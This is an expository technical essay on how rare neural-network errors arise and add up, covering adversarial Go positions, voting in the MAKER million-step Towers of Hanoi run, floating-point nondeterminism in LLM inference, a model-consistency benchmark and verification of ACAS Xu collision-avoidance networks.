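KataGo has adopted transformer networks since those tests. The first official ones appeared in July 2026, and by September they were producing its training games, according to its update log. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer, but the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not show whether a newly trained adversary could beat it.

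Recent human victories do not settle this either. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo 2–1, as reported in 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, he had five hours of thinking time against KataGo's 20 seconds per move, and he won by steadily securing territory, not with a cyclic attack.

In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could beat top Go programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. The report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), relies on his livestream remarks and gives no game records, so it is weak evidence about current programs.

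### When nobody chooses the inputs

Rare failures may matter little if no opponent can choose the inputs. The sphere network with an estimated error rate of 10^(−20) would make about one mistake every 3,000 years if it received a billion random points per second. Removing its remaining errors would be a waste of effort if all its inputs were random.

Defending against adversarial inputs can also reduce average performance. KataGo's developers devoted only a few tenths of a percent of its training games to cyclic and similar positions. Tseng and colleagues used far more adversarial games because they were more willing to sacrifice average strength. The developers' choice is reasonable for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games.

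Even without an adversary, the inputs a network receives in use can differ from those it was tested on. Ford and colleagues tested an image network on photographs with severe added noise. It classified 57% of the photographs correctly, but only 10% when the same kind of noisy images had been saved as compressed files. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had designed the compression to cause errors.

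Automatic optimisation can also select failures without anyone intending it. Suppose a network scores engineering designs and wrongly gives one in a million a higher score than any good design receives. If a program generates ten million random designs, about ten will be misscored this way, and if it keeps the design with the highest score, it will almost certainly keep one of those ten.

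## What one wrong step does to a long symbolic computation

Rare failures can also matter when nobody deliberately selects the inputs that cause them, if a task requires many correct steps in a row. A network that errs on one step in 100,000 would do extremely well on most tests, but in a computation of 100,000 steps it would make at least one error about 63% of the time.

This is a particular problem for symbolic tasks, in which fixed rules make each answer either right or wrong. Largely symbolic tasks include calculating a tax bill, deciding whether an insurance policy covers a claim, working out a drug dose and writing code. Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose by a factor of 1,000. A program that tests for "less than" instead of "at most" fails only when the two values are equal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points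 out that errors in running a hospital or processing a country's tax returns can cause anything from inconvenience to death.

### How small error rates add up

As with random tests, n independent steps that each fail with probability p are all correct with probability

(1 − p)^n.

| Error rate per step | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
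| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 693 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | 0.005% | about 69,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6.9 million |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p), or about 0.69/p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy can be very valuable. For example, raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes it feasible to run computations about ten times as long.

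The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the result. The last assumption is often reasonable, because later steps can apply the right rules to the wrong numbers. It fails if the model corrects its mistakes, or if a tool such as a proof checker rejects a wrong step.

### Slips and fixed failures

Repeating a failed step can help if the error was a slip, meaning one that occurs on some attempts and not on others. It doesn't help with a fixed failure, which recurs whenever the input is the same. The addition network that answered 0901 to 555+446 has a fixed failure, because it does the same calculation every time. Language models can also make slips, because they usually choose each token at random according to its probability.

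Suppose a model answers the same question three times and a program takes the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability p, and wrong answers always agree with each other, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, but a rate of 60% rises to about 65%, and a rate of 100% does not change.

The relevant p is the error rate on a particular input, which an average over inputs can hide. Consider a model that is wrong 60% of the time on 1% of inputs and always right on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.6%. If these errors were random and equally likely on every input, voting would cut the rate to about 0.01%. Instead, voting raises it to 0.65%.

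Voting among different networks can remove a fixed failure only if the networks fail on different inputs. The Neural GPUs failed on different inputs when multiplying zero-padded numbers, but on the same inputs when the addition required long carries.

If the network always fails on the same inputs, the n in the formula for n steps should count different inputs rather than total steps. Repeating a step adds no risk, because the network gives the same result each time. If it fails on one input in 100,000, a million-step computation that uses only 1,000 different inputs would have about a 99% chance of avoiding every failure, compared with 0.005% if every step had a new input.

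### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues showed that voting can keep a computation of over a million steps correct when most errors are slips. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

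It handled each move as follows:

1. A language model received the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position. It had to return the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format.
3. It collected further answers until one of them had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning move and position to a new call to the model, which saw nothing else of what had happened before.

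Suppose that each valid answer is correct with probability q, and that all wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one step in a thousand wrong. At exactly that rate, the chance of completing the puzzle without voting would be about 10^(−456). Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes would cut the error rate to about one step in a billion and raise the chance of completing the puzzle to 99.9%. In the actual run, they found no errors in the million steps.

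The lead in votes required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call had to produce many moves, the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long answers rarely match exactly. Splitting the task into single moves is therefore as important as the voting.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting as "stochastic redundancy" rather than a deterministic check. Voting works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. To see whether errors recurred, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would have had about ten errors, so this is good evidence that most errors were random. But the test was too small to find a repeatable failure that affects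 only one step in 100,000.

The full run came close to such a failure. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. Some answers moved disk 13 onto that peg because they treated disk 14 as the top disk, which would have made the move legal. These answers put disk 13 in different places in the new list, so their votes were split between two candidates, and the correct answer eventually won.

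If the correct answer at a step like this had a probability of only 40% and a single wrong answer had the other 60%, the correct answer would win 23% of the time when the required lead was three votes and less than 2% of the time when it was ten. One such step among a million would be enough to make the whole computation unreliable. Requiring a larger lead corrects only slips, and at this step it would make the computation less reliable.

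The experiment also left out planning, since every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle. A conventional program could have done the same work almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether language models can carry out instructions reliably. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, models also decided how to split up each problem. With enough votes, this system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of those of six-digit numbers.

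### Errors that lead to more errors

In MAKER, each call to the model starts afresh. Sinha and colleagues studied what happens when a model's earlier answers stay in its context. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

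All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the total was still 0, so they only had to copy a number. The best of these models, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns more than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error would not have passed one half until turn 69.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse than at the start even with a perfect history, which suggests that long inputs alone caused some of the decline. But the models also did worse as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still showed self-conditioning.

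Self-conditioning makes the errors in a failed run cluster. It cannot reduce the chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after the first error. Qwen3-32B's failures within 15 turns must therefore have begun for another reason, such as the longer input or the larger totals.

Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned at length before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. All three models date from 2025, so these results do not describe current ability.

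Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped Gemma3-12B only slightly in this task, much less than written reasoning did. One possible reason is that all the votes came from the same model looking at the same history, so they could share the same errors. Removing older turns from the input helped considerably, which fits this explanation. MAKER's success also fits, since MAKER showed the model only the current position and the last move.

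### When two tokens are nearly tied

A language model can also give different answers to the same question when it always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two runs of one model that had written identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, the next word was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". Each run then continued from a different word, so all the later text could differ.

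The numbers differ because rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, since 0.1 is too small to change 10^20, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order partly to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this, showing that a graphics processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. It attributes the changes mainly to servers batching requests from several users. The number of requests in a batch affects how the processor splits up its sums, so the answer to one question can depend on how busy the server is. Keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size prevents this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this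 fix to SGLang, a program for running language models.

Outputs diverge much more often when the arithmetic is less precise. Yuan and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs diverged on more than 90% of the problems in the 16-bit format bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

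Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 arithmetic word problems in two 16-bit formats, and the outputs diverged on 59 of them. Where they diverged, the median gap between the two highest scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In outputs that agreed, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9. Changing the format typically shifted each score by about 0.026, which can reverse a near-tie but not a gap of 5.9.

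Near-ties explain only about half of these cases. In the other 29, the gap was at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute the change to differences that had built up earlier in the calculation. Recalculating the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the gap was below 0.001 raised the number of identical outputs from 41 to 63.

Many token changes are harmless. For example, a correct solution can begin with either "I know" or "I have". When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs in the two formats, the text was identical for only 26.2% of problems, but the test result was the same for 97.6%. The same model's accuracy on word problems was similar in the two formats, at 27% and 28%, but it solved nine of 100 problems only in the first format and ten only in the second. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as among all tokens, and a changed digit is much more likely to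 spoil a calculation than a changed verb.

Making a model deterministic makes its answers repeatable, but not necessarily correct. If a near-tie between two digits sometimes leads to the wrong one, fixing the order of additions will produce either the right digit every time or the wrong digit every time. If the digit is always wrong, running the model again no longer reveals the error.

### How consistent current models are

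*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer a whole family correctly if it tried each of the four questions four times.

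The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They averaged only 86% when all 16 attempts had to be correct:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in a family right | All 16 if errors were evenly spread slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
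| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The last column raises the single-attempt accuracy to the 16th power. The models did much better than this, so their errors must be concentrated on certain questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave at least one right answer in four attempts on 97.9% of questions, barely more than it answered correctly in a single attempt. Nearly all its errors were therefore fixed failures, and even a perfect way of choosing among the four answers would have corrected almost none of them.

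Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in the 16-attempt score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family, it usually got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, so voting among different models would be of limited use there.

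These scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had failed. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly.

### Which errors lie near a boundary

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The most common mistake, misjudging a position, direction or path, accounted for 31% of wrong answers. If an arrow clearly points at one object and a model names another, the picture may be far from any point where the correct answer would change, and the boundary explanation does not fit such an error. Extra reasoning also does little to correct it. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its 16-attempt score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on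 questions about images.

Miscounting made up another 23% of wrong answers, and more than half of the counting errors Kelly and colleagues examined were near misses, usually off by one. A model that estimates a count with some noise and then rounds it would make errors like these, much as Qwen3-4B did with carries. But a model that overlooks a partly hidden object would also be off by one. The benchmark did not measure the models' internal estimates, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. An error of one is the smallest possible counting error, so it does not fit the second peak at large errors that defines bimodal error.

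When two tokens are nearly tied, the model is close to a decision boundary, but the correct answer to the task often doesn't depend on which token it picks. For example, a word problem has the same answer whether the first sentence of the solution begins with "have" or "know". MAKER's misreading at step 10,241 is harder to classify. The model chose the wrong end of a list, which resembles the attention errors in which a network selects the wrong item, but we can't tell whether the two ends were nearly tied without the scores inside the model.

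The clearest boundary errors in the benchmark involve familiar questions with one detail changed. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Changing a few words of a riddle can change its answer, making the textbook answer completely wrong. The altered riddle is then a boundary input in the sense that Gardner and colleagues use for ordinary language.

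## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network in place of an exact table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. About once a second, it takes measurements of another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. A table defines the intended advisory for millions of encounters, and researchers have proposed replacing it with small neural networks. The table makes it possible to check the networks against the correct answer on every input, which can't be done for most tasks.

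### The table and its replacement

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe an encounter by seven variables:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
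- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The table holds a score for every advisory at each of 120 million grid points, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Measurements rarely fall exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one.

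These 600 million scores take up more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted a version below 120 MB that could run on older certified flight computers. They first trained one network with about 600,000 weights. It took up 2.4 MB but needed 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine time ranges and five previous advisories. Only one of these runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the whole set takes up less than 3 MB and that each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

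### When two scores are nearly equal

The large network's scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.923, while the table's scores have a standard deviation of about 18. The effect of such an error depends on the margin between the two best advisories. Suppose that in two encounters the network scores a strong left turn 0.5 too low and a strong right turn 0.5 too high:

| Encounter | Source of scores | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory |
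|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the right | Table | −3.0 | −14.0 | Left |
| | Network | −3.5 | −13.5 | Left |
| Intruder almost straight ahead | Table | −6.0 | −6.3 | Left |
| | Network | −6.5 | −5.8 | Right |

The same errors have no effect in the first encounter but reverse the turn in the second. Near-ties like the second are hard to avoid because in a perfectly symmetrical head-on encounter, a left turn and a right turn are equally good.

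For the same reason, a reversed turn can be less serious than it looks. In the table, turning right in the second encounter scores only 0.3 worse than turning left. The aircraft should be almost as safe if it keeps turning right, but it loses time if it turns left for a few seconds and then right. The system takes the previous advisory as an input so that it can be consistent from one second to the next.

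Julian and colleagues found that the two best advisories had close scores in many states. When they trained a network to minimise the mean squared error of the scores, it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. This raised the figure to 90–94%, and the large network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of all states.

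The table also contains a jump in the scores themselves. If the previous advisory was a turn and flying straight would bring the two aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the table applies a penalty that lowers the score for "clear of conflict". Far from the intruder, this score is about 0 just outside the affected band of positions and −15 or lower inside it. The small networks reproduced the band poorly and also made larger errors elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it with a formula after the network had run. This gave the network a smoother function to learn, and its scores became more accurate even at close range.

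### Accuracy where the aircraft has to turn

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. They divided the table's states into those where the advisory is "clear of conflict" and those that need a turn, then measured how often each network agreed with the table:

| Network | Clear-of-conflict states | States that need a turn |
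|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average would hide this difference because most states need no turn. If 5% of states needed one, the first network would agree with the table on 95.7% of all states. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would agree on 95% and would never avoid a collision.

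Boniol and colleagues explain that the clear-of-conflict states form large, uniform regions, while the states that need a turn form narrow regions with complicated boundaries. A larger share of the turn states therefore lies near a boundary. This fits the boundary explanation, but the comparison does not test it directly because it does not separate states near a boundary from states further away. It also does not measure how large the errors are. If the correct answer is a strong left turn, a weak left turn and a right turn count as the same error.

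The networks may also have learned from a different table. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, while the table that Julian and colleagues describe has 120 million states in total. Differences between the tables could cause some of the disagreement and might help explain why these figures are so far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for turns, although the 90–94% is also for a much larger network.

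### Every advisory in 12 megabytes

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the table with binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Take a function that is 1 when y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. A full tree that tests all three variables on every path has seven question boxes. A diagram that starts with y needs only three, because no more tests are needed if y is 0, and z doesn't need testing if x is 1. Diagrams also save space by merging identical parts.

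The researchers encode each state in the table as 30 bits. They number the values of each variable so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit, which helps neighbouring states with the same advisory share parts of the diagram. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one of the five tables, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 boxes to 483,638.

The finished diagrams are 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total, compared with 944 MB for each original table. Part of the reduction comes from leaving out the scores, but a list of advisories alone, at one byte per state, would still take about 90 MB per table. The researchers checked the resulting program against every table entry and found no differences. On a desktop computer, the program took 0.45 microseconds per advisory on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

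Because the diagrams don't store scores, they work only for a single intruder. When there are several, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them before it chooses an advisory. It also averages scores over several possible positions when its sensor readings are uncertain, which the diagrams cannot do. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

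### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can prove that a network meets a condition on every input in a continuous range, including the inputs between grid points. It works for ReLU networks because each ReLU outputs either 0 or its input, and once that choice is fixed for every unit, the whole network is a linear function.

For example, take the two-unit step ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). To prove that its output is below 0.5 whenever x is at most 0.4, look for a counterexample in each combination of modes:

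1. If both units output 0, the output is 0, which is too low.
2. If only the first unit is active, the output is x, so a counterexample would need an x that is both at least 0.5 and at most 0.4.
3. If both units are active, x is at least 1, which is outside the range.
4. The second unit cannot be active alone, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. With 300 units, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

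Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. It starts with trial values that may break the rules for some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It considers a unit's two modes separately only after repairing that unit five times. Often, setting the modes of about 10% of the units determined the modes of all the others.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Properties 3 and 4 require that a network never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks after about four and a half days of computation but ran out of time on the other four.

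Verification has become much faster since then. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network they apply to. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 186 checks on these networks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished.

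When a property does not always hold, it can still be useful to know how often it fails. Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 35 networks, and Katz and colleagues judged these violations acceptable. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of violating property 2.

Because of rounding, a counterexample very close to a decision boundary can be valid in one program and invalid in another. Ladner and colleagues now run every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, they neither penalise the program that found the counterexample nor treat it as proof that the property fails.

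### Why a proof does not make the network equal to the table

A network can satisfy all ten properties and still disagree with the table. Property 3, for example, rules out only one of the five advisories, so a network that advised a left turn wherever the table advised a right turn would still satisfy it. The properties also cover only selected parts of the input space.

The network and the table can also give different advisories where the network violates a property. Property 8 requires that, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the next should be either another weak left turn or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where the network gave neither, and Katz and colleagues confirmed that the table's advisory for that input differed from the network's. Boniol and colleagues later proved that their table satisfies property 8 everywhere.

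The table violates some of the other properties. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Boniol and colleagues found violations in two of their five tables, both for a previous advisory of a right turn. Reluplex had proved the property for one network, which covers only one previous advisory, so the two results need not conflict. Boniol and colleagues also report violations of properties 1 and 2. But the original versions of these properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not store, so they cannot have checked exactly the same properties.

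Local robustness, another kind of property, requires a network to give the same advisory for all inputs within some distance of a chosen input. Katz and colleagues tested this for five inputs on one network. For one input, they found a different advisory within a distance of 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025.

No useful network can have this property everywhere. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one could then move from any input to any other in short steps without changing the advisory. The network would therefore give the same advisory for every encounter.

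### Storing every disagreement

A safety net makes a network agree exactly with a table by storing the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems. HCAS advises turns and assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while VCAS advises climbs and descents. The researchers prepare the safety net before the flight:

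1. Train networks on every state in the table.
2. Run the networks on every state and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store each state where they disagree, along with the correct advisory.

In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point and looks for that state in the store. If the state is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network, which is known to match the table at that point. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point however poor the network is, although a poorer network requires a larger store.

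| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per state | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that the full system would need (one MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). But HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables, and a plain list of their advisories would take less space than either safety net. The experiment shows that the method gives exact results on the grid, but it is weak evidence that the method saves memory.

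The store is large partly because it uses 210 to 280 bytes per stored state. The researchers estimate that 13 to 17 bytes would be enough, which would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. At 13 bytes, the store is smaller than a plain list only if the network is wrong on fewer than one state in 13 (7.7%). The saving could be greater for a larger table, where the networks might take up less of the total, provided errors stayed rare.

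Training small VCAS networks to pick the right advisory, instead of reproducing all the scores, reduced their mistakes and made the store at least ten times smaller. This discards the scores, so these safety nets, like the decision diagrams, have difficulty handling several intruders. Christensen and colleagues think the HCAS networks also make errors because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. They suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

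The method works only under certain conditions:

- **Someone must be able to check every input.** This is easy for 36.5 million states and may be feasible for the full ACAS Xu, with about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table. It is not feasible for all pairs of 32-bit numbers.
- **The correct answer must be known for every input.** Here the table supplies it.
- **The network must give the same answers in flight as it did during the check.** On a different processor, rounding could reverse a near-tie that the store does not cover.
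- **Rounding to the grid must be acceptable.** The guarantee does not show that the advisory at the nearest grid point is best for the actual encounter.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that did cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether every advisory the network could give in each box was consistent with the table. They stored the table's entries for every box where they could not prove this. This gives a stronger guarantee, but they checked only one value for each aircraft's speed and for the time to loss of vertical separation.

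### Where a network can do better than the table

ACAS Xu is meant to avoid collisions, and a network that differs from its table does not always make one more likely. The table gives the same advisory for every encounter that rounds to the same grid point, even when a different advisory would be better for some of them. A network's scores change smoothly between grid points. In one simulated encounter, Julian and colleagues' networks issued an alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near-collision.

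The large network also did better on average. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, it had about 18% fewer near-collisions than the table. The researchers then tested the smaller networks against an updated table in 10 million encounters:

| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 4.75% |
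| With the "clear of conflict" penalty calculated separately | 1.564 | 4.35% |
| Also trained for adjustments made in flight | 1.451 | 3.14% |

The last change corrected a harmful side effect of the special loss. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The loss had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, so these adjustments often failed to change the network's advisory when they would have changed the table's.

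The final networks had 1.4% fewer near-collisions than the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 against 1,472, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The networks still reversed turns more often than the table did. These results are good evidence that the networks were about as safe as the table on average, but little evidence of how safe they were in rare encounters.

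In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues tried to prove safety over whole encounters. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, that the intruder never turns, and that the encounter begins at a distance of 8,000 feet. After 12 days of computation, they had proved that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart for 90.3% of starting positions and headings. The share was only about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The unproved cases may also be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more reliable controller in those cases.

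But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions in all permitted encounters and instead found many near-collisions, even with perfect sensors and perfectly executed turns. Their search also found failures at more extreme speeds than random simulations had. These results do not show that the table would have prevented the near-collisions. A decision diagram or safety net that copies the table exactly would also copy any unsafe advisories in it.

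## Ways to make the result exact or to catch the error

A safety net can make a network agree with a table because someone can check every entry. Addition has no longest input, so nobody can check every sum, and most questions in ordinary language have no table of answers. Cold attention, training on long carries and voting can make failures much rarer, but testing alone cannot show that none are left. Four other approaches differ in what they guarantee:

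| Approach | Possible guarantee | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a small discrete machine and prove it correct | Right on every valid input, of any length | Recordings of a known procedure, and a proof for each task | The original network may behave differently from the machine |
| Calculate the weights from a program | Same result as the program, within limits on size and precision | Far more computation than running the program directly | Rounding, inputs the design does not allow, a faulty program |
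| Use an ordinary program or a proof checker | An exact calculation or a valid proof | Someone must state the problem formally | The statement may be wrong |
| Decline to answer when the margin is small | None, unless the largest possible disturbance is known | Unanswered questions | Wrong answers with a large margin |

### Learning from recorded steps

Papazov and colleagues combined learning with proof. They trained networks on recordings of an expert program calculating on a grid of symbols. For each step, the recordings include the symbol the program read, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. They omit the program's internal state, such as whether it is holding a carry, so the network has to learn what to store.

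The network's memory is a list of numbers, h. For each symbol it can read, the network has three tables of weights. It multiplies h by two of them to choose what to write and where to move, and by the third to get its new memory.

If one entry of h is 1 and the rest are 0, the position of the 1 can represent a state. With suitable weights, the network then behaves exactly like a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for each combination of state and symbol. The expert for binary addition has 11 states, and the one for decimal multiplication has 108.

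The researchers tested each network on ten random pairs of long numbers. A structured test covered every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 999…9 and 111…1. The expert adds the second number one digit at a time, so for this pair its first addition sends a carry through every digit of the first number. To pass, a network had to match every one of the expert's actions.

| Task | Recordings | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers in tests | Networks that passed both tests at that length |
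|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s takes about 50 million steps, and the successful networks got every step right. All nine binary addition networks passed the test on random 5,000-digit numbers, and only the test on numbers with repeated digits revealed that four of them were faulty.

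### Why longer tests are not enough

Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that matches the expert on every binary sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so even a training set with every such short sum could not rule it out. Most of the networks with enough capacity to learn this faulty machine still passed the tests on longer sums, so training seems to favour the general rule. The researchers leave the reason open.

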